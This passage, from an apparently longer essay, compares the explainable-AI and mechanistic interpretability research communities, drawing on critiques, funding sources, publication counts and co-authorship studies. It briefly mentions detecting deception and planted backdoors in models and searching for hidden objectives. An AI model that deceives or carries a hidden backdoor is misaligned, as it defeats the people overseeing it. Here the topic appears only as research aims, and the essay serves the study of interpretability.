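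Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which mechanistic researchers call polysemantic. They call the underlying overlap of concepts superposition. Other researchers had been studying the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper on representing words numerically had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition". Casper says that the early circuits articles barely discussed this literature, although the researchers who wrote them seem to have known of it, and that later work from Anthropic discussed it much more thoroughly. By then the two groups were using different terms for the same problem, so someone searching for one term would miss work that used the other.

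His other comparisons are more debatable. He likens reverse engineering a network to program synthesis, the notoriously hard problem of getting software to write a program from a description or examples of what it should do. He thinks mechanistic researchers have avoided that problem by choosing behaviours simple enough for a person to guess the algorithm. He also considers detecting deception in a model almost the same technical problem as detecting a planted backdoor.

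Readers of the post disputed both. One thought the link to program synthesis was possible but far from obvious, and said it was much too strong to claim that researchers had "reinvented" that field. The same reader also pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed, but said that such work should eventually produce competitive engineering tools, and he saw no clear trend towards them after six years of research on circuits. Another reader objected that deception is a fuzzier category than a backdoor, since it depends on how a model reasons and need not involve a sharp change in behaviour. In a separate comment, a reader defended reframing old ideas.

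These objections weaken the comparisons with program synthesis and backdoors more than they weaken the entanglement example. Reframing an idea can be valuable, but researchers who do so can still cite the people who had it first. The entanglement example also favours the community explanation, because both groups wanted to know why one neuron responds to many things.

Casper's views are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that the two communities stand apart because their aims differ. He shares the safety community's concerns but drew the opposite conclusion from them. In a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast, he argued that the field needs both basic science and engineering, and that many people should work on practical tools in case powerful AI arrives soon. Someone who thinks time is short has good reason to use whatever already works, including methods from XAI.

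### What funders asked for

DARPA's XAI programme asked research teams for systems that users could understand, manage and trust to the right degree. Its test problems involved analysts sifting through large amounts of data and operators supervising autonomous machines. Both groups have to act on a system's outputs, though neither resembles our loan applicant.

European grants often had a similar emphasis. The European Research Council funded XAI, a project in Pisa led by the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti, to give people meaningful explanations of decisions by opaque systems. The European Union also funded NL4XAI, a network that trained doctoral students to build explanations in ordinary language. Such grants also support a community, because the students meet each other and learn which problems the field considers important. However, the grants did not limit researchers to explaining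 single outputs. The Pisa project also aimed to combine many local explanations into a global one.

Mechanistic interpretability had other sources of funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their resources, have given millions in grants for it. They list Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders. Student societies at elite universities discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals, which is one way a field recruits people.

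AI companies were the other large supporters. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen of them (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, second only to research on human feedback (39%). But the review included only papers relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, so its figures don't measure how the companies divided their effort between reverse engineering models and explaining outputs to customers.

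Aims and institutions shaped each other. MATS probably tied the aim of understanding a network's weights more firmly to safety, but it cannot have created that aim, because Olah used the term "mechanistic" before the programme existed. Charities that feared a catastrophe paid to train people who shared the fear, and those people then proposed more research for the charities to fund. In XAI, a call for explanations that users could trust gave researchers a reason to describe their work in those terms, whatever had first interested them.

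Funding can also change what researchers call their work without changing the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many NLP researchers adopted the label "mechanistic" as students and funders became keen on it. Many of these researchers were continuing their earlier work, so the titles of their grants would be a misleading guide to their aims.

Publishing norms also changed. In 2023 some people in the alignment community still argued against publishing interpretability research. A year later, Delaney and colleagues described mechanistic work as relatively unproblematic to publish and well suited to universities, because it does not require the largest models. The research still had the same purpose, but one reason for keeping it out of journals had weakened.

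### What publication counts can show

Mechanistic interpretability looks tiny in simple publication counts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for the names of both fields.

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Mechanistic interpretability" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 | 311 to 1 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 9 | 142 to 1 |
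| 2024 | 1,963 | 23 | 85 to 1 |

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain why such figures mislead. The database leaves out blogs and forums, where mechanistic researchers published much of their early work. Many papers on probing or related topics never use the word "mechanistic". In other databases the phrase returns unrelated papers, because biologists and doctors also look for mechanisms. A search of the medical database PubMed returned mostly papers about mechanisms in medicine, including one that combined machine learning with a model of brain tumour growth. The choice of phrase also affects the XAI count, since "interpretable machine learning" alone had 960 publications in 2024. The falling ratio could mean that the mechanistic field grew quickly, that existing researchers adopted its name, or both.

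A survey of leading conferences gives a very different impression. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected the 2023 and 2024 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, and searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

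| Topic | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| Feature attribution and saliency maps | 18% |
| Attribution to training data | 2% |

One paper can count under several topics, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that researchers also describe many of their own papers on sparse autoencoders as mechanistic. The counts for mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution differ by only about six papers, too few to rank the two topics.

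The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The table is somewhat reassuring, because a 12% rate of wrong "yes" answers on every topic would have made more than a tenth of the papers appear to be about training data, and only 2% did. The model may still have confused neighbouring topics, such as concept-based and mechanistic work.

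A ratio of 85 to 1 in one source is consistent with near equality in another, because Web of Science covers every discipline and most people who use explanation methods are not machine-learning researchers. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, mapped 3,488 journal articles from 2017 to 2025 that had "XAI" or a similar phrase in the title. They sorted the articles into 22 groups by the works they cite. One group relies on heatmap methods for image networks, another on LIME and SHAP, and another on older models built from decision trees. Articles in these groups apply the methods to brain tumours, plant diseases, financial fraud and satellite images. The largest group consists of surveys and conceptual papers.

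None of the 22 groups is named after circuits or any other mechanistic work. This is limited evidence of separation, because few mechanistic papers have "XAI" in the title and the search left out conference papers. It does suggest that few XAI journal articles build on mechanistic research. The groups also varied somewhat between repeated runs of the analysis, whose agreement scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical groupings.

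Both explanations treat XAI as a single community, and the map gives reason to doubt that it is one. Two articles that cited the same works were hardly more likely than a random pair to share keywords (correlation 0.04). Someone using SHAP to study satellite images may share little more than the tool with someone using it to detect fraud. Many of these authors probably care more about their application than about explanation.

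A review's selection criteria can reproduce the divide that a later count of its references finds. Sawant and Krejčí restricted their review of mechanistic work to studies of model internals and excluded "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that only alter a model's inputs. These limits are reasonable, but with them in place, SHAP's absence from the reference list would not show whether mechanistic researchers read about SHAP.

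### Who writes with whom

No study of citations or co-authorship between XAI and mechanistic interpretability appears to have been published, so the distance between the two literatures is unknown. The nearest substitute is a study of AI safety and AI ethics, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It splits interpretability between the two fields, placing the inspection of opaque mechanisms under safety and transparency towards the people a system affects under ethics.

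A study of co-authorship in safety and ethics research found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs were within five steps of each other in the co-author network, compared with the 21.5% expected if field labels were assigned at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields.

Some of these findings are less striking than they look. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the best-connected 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and would appear however the groups were drawn. The classification depends on keywords, and 51.0% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. These authors may not have engaged deeply with both fields, but they were hardly cut off from either.

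Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields remain separate despite overlapping themes. Their data cannot establish this, since intellectual differences could also explain the low rates of collaboration. They describe safety researchers as concerned with control and ethics researchers as concerned with justice, and people with such different concerns might write few papers together even if they attended all the same conferences.

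A study that could separate the explanations would need to record aims and communities independently. For each pair of papers i and j, with j the older, researchers could estimate

log-odds that i cites j = a + b × (same aim) + c × (same community) + d × (similarity of topic)

where "same aim" and "same community" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone would have to judge each paper's aim from its text without knowing the authors, and judge its community from where the authors trained and published. If aims explain the distance, b should be large and c close to zero. If community explains it, the reverse should hold. The estimate would depend heavily on papers that share an aim but not a community, such as the NLP research that mechanistic researchers overlooked.

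### The return to gradients

Without such a study, the best evidence comes from people and methods that moved between the two communities. Mechanistic researchers had defined their field in contrast to saliency maps, many of which rely on gradients. They later used gradients themselves, most directly in attribution patching. In their list of methods, Zhang and colleagues date the input version of this calculation to 2017 and attribution patching to 2023. LIME dates from 2016 and its counterpart for internal components from 2024.

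The delay could be a symptom of isolation, but it could also have a simpler cause. Fast approximations matter more for large models, and mechanistic researchers began with small ones. The survival of the separate name is more informative, because the technical contrast that had justified it largely disappeared. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still found that the communities studied these methods mostly in isolation and used different terms for similar ideas.

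The aims explanation can account for part of this. A mechanistic researcher uses a gradient to find which attention head to study next, while a bank might use one to tell an applicant that her income counted against her. These different uses would be a reason to present results differently, but not to ignore what the other side had learned about how gradients fail, since a misleading gradient is a problem for both. The community explanation therefore fits this case better.

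### Researchers who met after being overlooked

One commenter on Casper's post added an example of neglect. Safety researchers had developed causal scrubbing, a way to test a hypothesis about what a network's parts do, but the commenter thought they had not engaged deeply with a closely related theory of causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. In that theory, a simple model explains a network if interventions on the simple model have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Both groups had almost the same immediate aim, a rigorous test of mechanistic explanations.

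Two years later, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of the field. Potts wrote a discussion paper for the meeting and then published it as *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Casper's position changed in a similar way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agenda for the field, and Casper co-wrote it with Nanda, several researchers from Anthropic and others.

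Neither Potts nor Casper had to adopt a new aim before moving closer to the mechanistic community. Potts already studied causal explanations of networks, and Casper already worked on safety. They moved closer when the community opened its meetings and papers to more people, as the community explanation predicts. However, two prominent researchers are a small sample, and organisers are more likely to invite critics whose interests resemble their own. These cases therefore don't show that an invitation would have the same effect on a specialist in explanations for loan applicants.

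### A change of aim without a change of company

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind offers the opposite test, since it moved away from complete reverse engineering while its surroundings stayed much the same. Wiblin reports that Nanda went from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In 2016, NLP researchers were already using probes, one of the team's preferred tools.

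A team that gave up on complete explanations still calls its work mechanistic interpretability and still debates its plans on the forums where the field grew up. This counts against the idea that the ambition to reverse engineer whole models defines the community. It doesn't count against other accounts based on aims, because the team's ultimate aim is still to make advanced AI safe, and that may be what holds the group together.

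### From heatmaps to neurons in Berlin

The Berlin researchers crossed in the other direction, moving gradually towards the mechanistic aim from within XAI and without joining the safety forums. They began with relevance propagation, one of the saliency methods that Olah wanted to distinguish from circuits. By 2025 they were describing every neuron in a classifier so that engineers could check it part by part, and the title of their SemanticLens paper includes the phrase "mechanistic understanding".

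If aims explain the distance between the two communities, this should have brought them close to mechanistic researchers. There are some signs that it did. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list SemanticLens among mechanistic techniques, in the same passage as the logit lens, a method that an anonymous blogger introduced in 2020 for reading a language model's intermediate predictions. But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka regard all mechanistic work as a branch of XAI, so they were unlikely to separate the two. It would be better evidence if researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind built on the Berlin work, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

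The Berlin case is still evidence that some researchers trained in XAI want to do more than explain single outputs. The group's aim grew out of its own results. Once heatmaps had shown that classifiers relied on a source tag and a blue border, it was natural to ask what else the classifiers had learned.

### Mechanistic researchers in Europe

XAI has deep roots in continental Europe, while many of the best-known mechanistic researchers work in San Francisco or London. But continental universities also do a fair amount of mechanistic research, which is evidence against the idea that geography and local funding kept the traditions apart. Bereska and Gavves, who wrote an early review of the field, work in Amsterdam and share the field's concern with safety. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka work in Wrocław. Williams and colleagues are mostly philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen.

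These groups read both literatures. Rabiza, who also approaches the subject from philosophy, cites both papers on explainable AI and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including one of Casper's critiques. Combining the two literatures seems to take no special effort for a reader who belongs to neither community.

The European cases do not clearly favour either explanation. Bereska and Gavves adopted the safety community's aim along with its methods, as the aims explanation would predict. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka adopted the methods but kept the vocabulary of XAI and its interest in trustworthy systems, which suggests that where people trained affects how they describe their work. Most of the European work also appeared after mechanistic researchers had begun publishing in ordinary academic venues, which made mechanistic research easier to find than in 2021.

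### Where the difference in aims is enough

Some people on the mechanistic side would also like to serve XAI's traditional audience. Amodei writes that companies cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions, which the law may require lenders to explain, and that better interpretability would help. So the aims overlap, at least in principle. But this is one example in an essay mostly about other things, and it doesn't show that his company has anyone working on the problem.

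A lawyer or designer who helps loan applicants has little reason at present to take a similar interest in reverse engineering, since she can find out what income would have secured a loan without looking inside the model. She and a researcher looking for hidden objectives would rarely need to cite each other, even if they shared a building, a funder and a yearly conference. The researchers in Berlin and San Francisco have more need to cite each other, because they both want to know what a neuron does.
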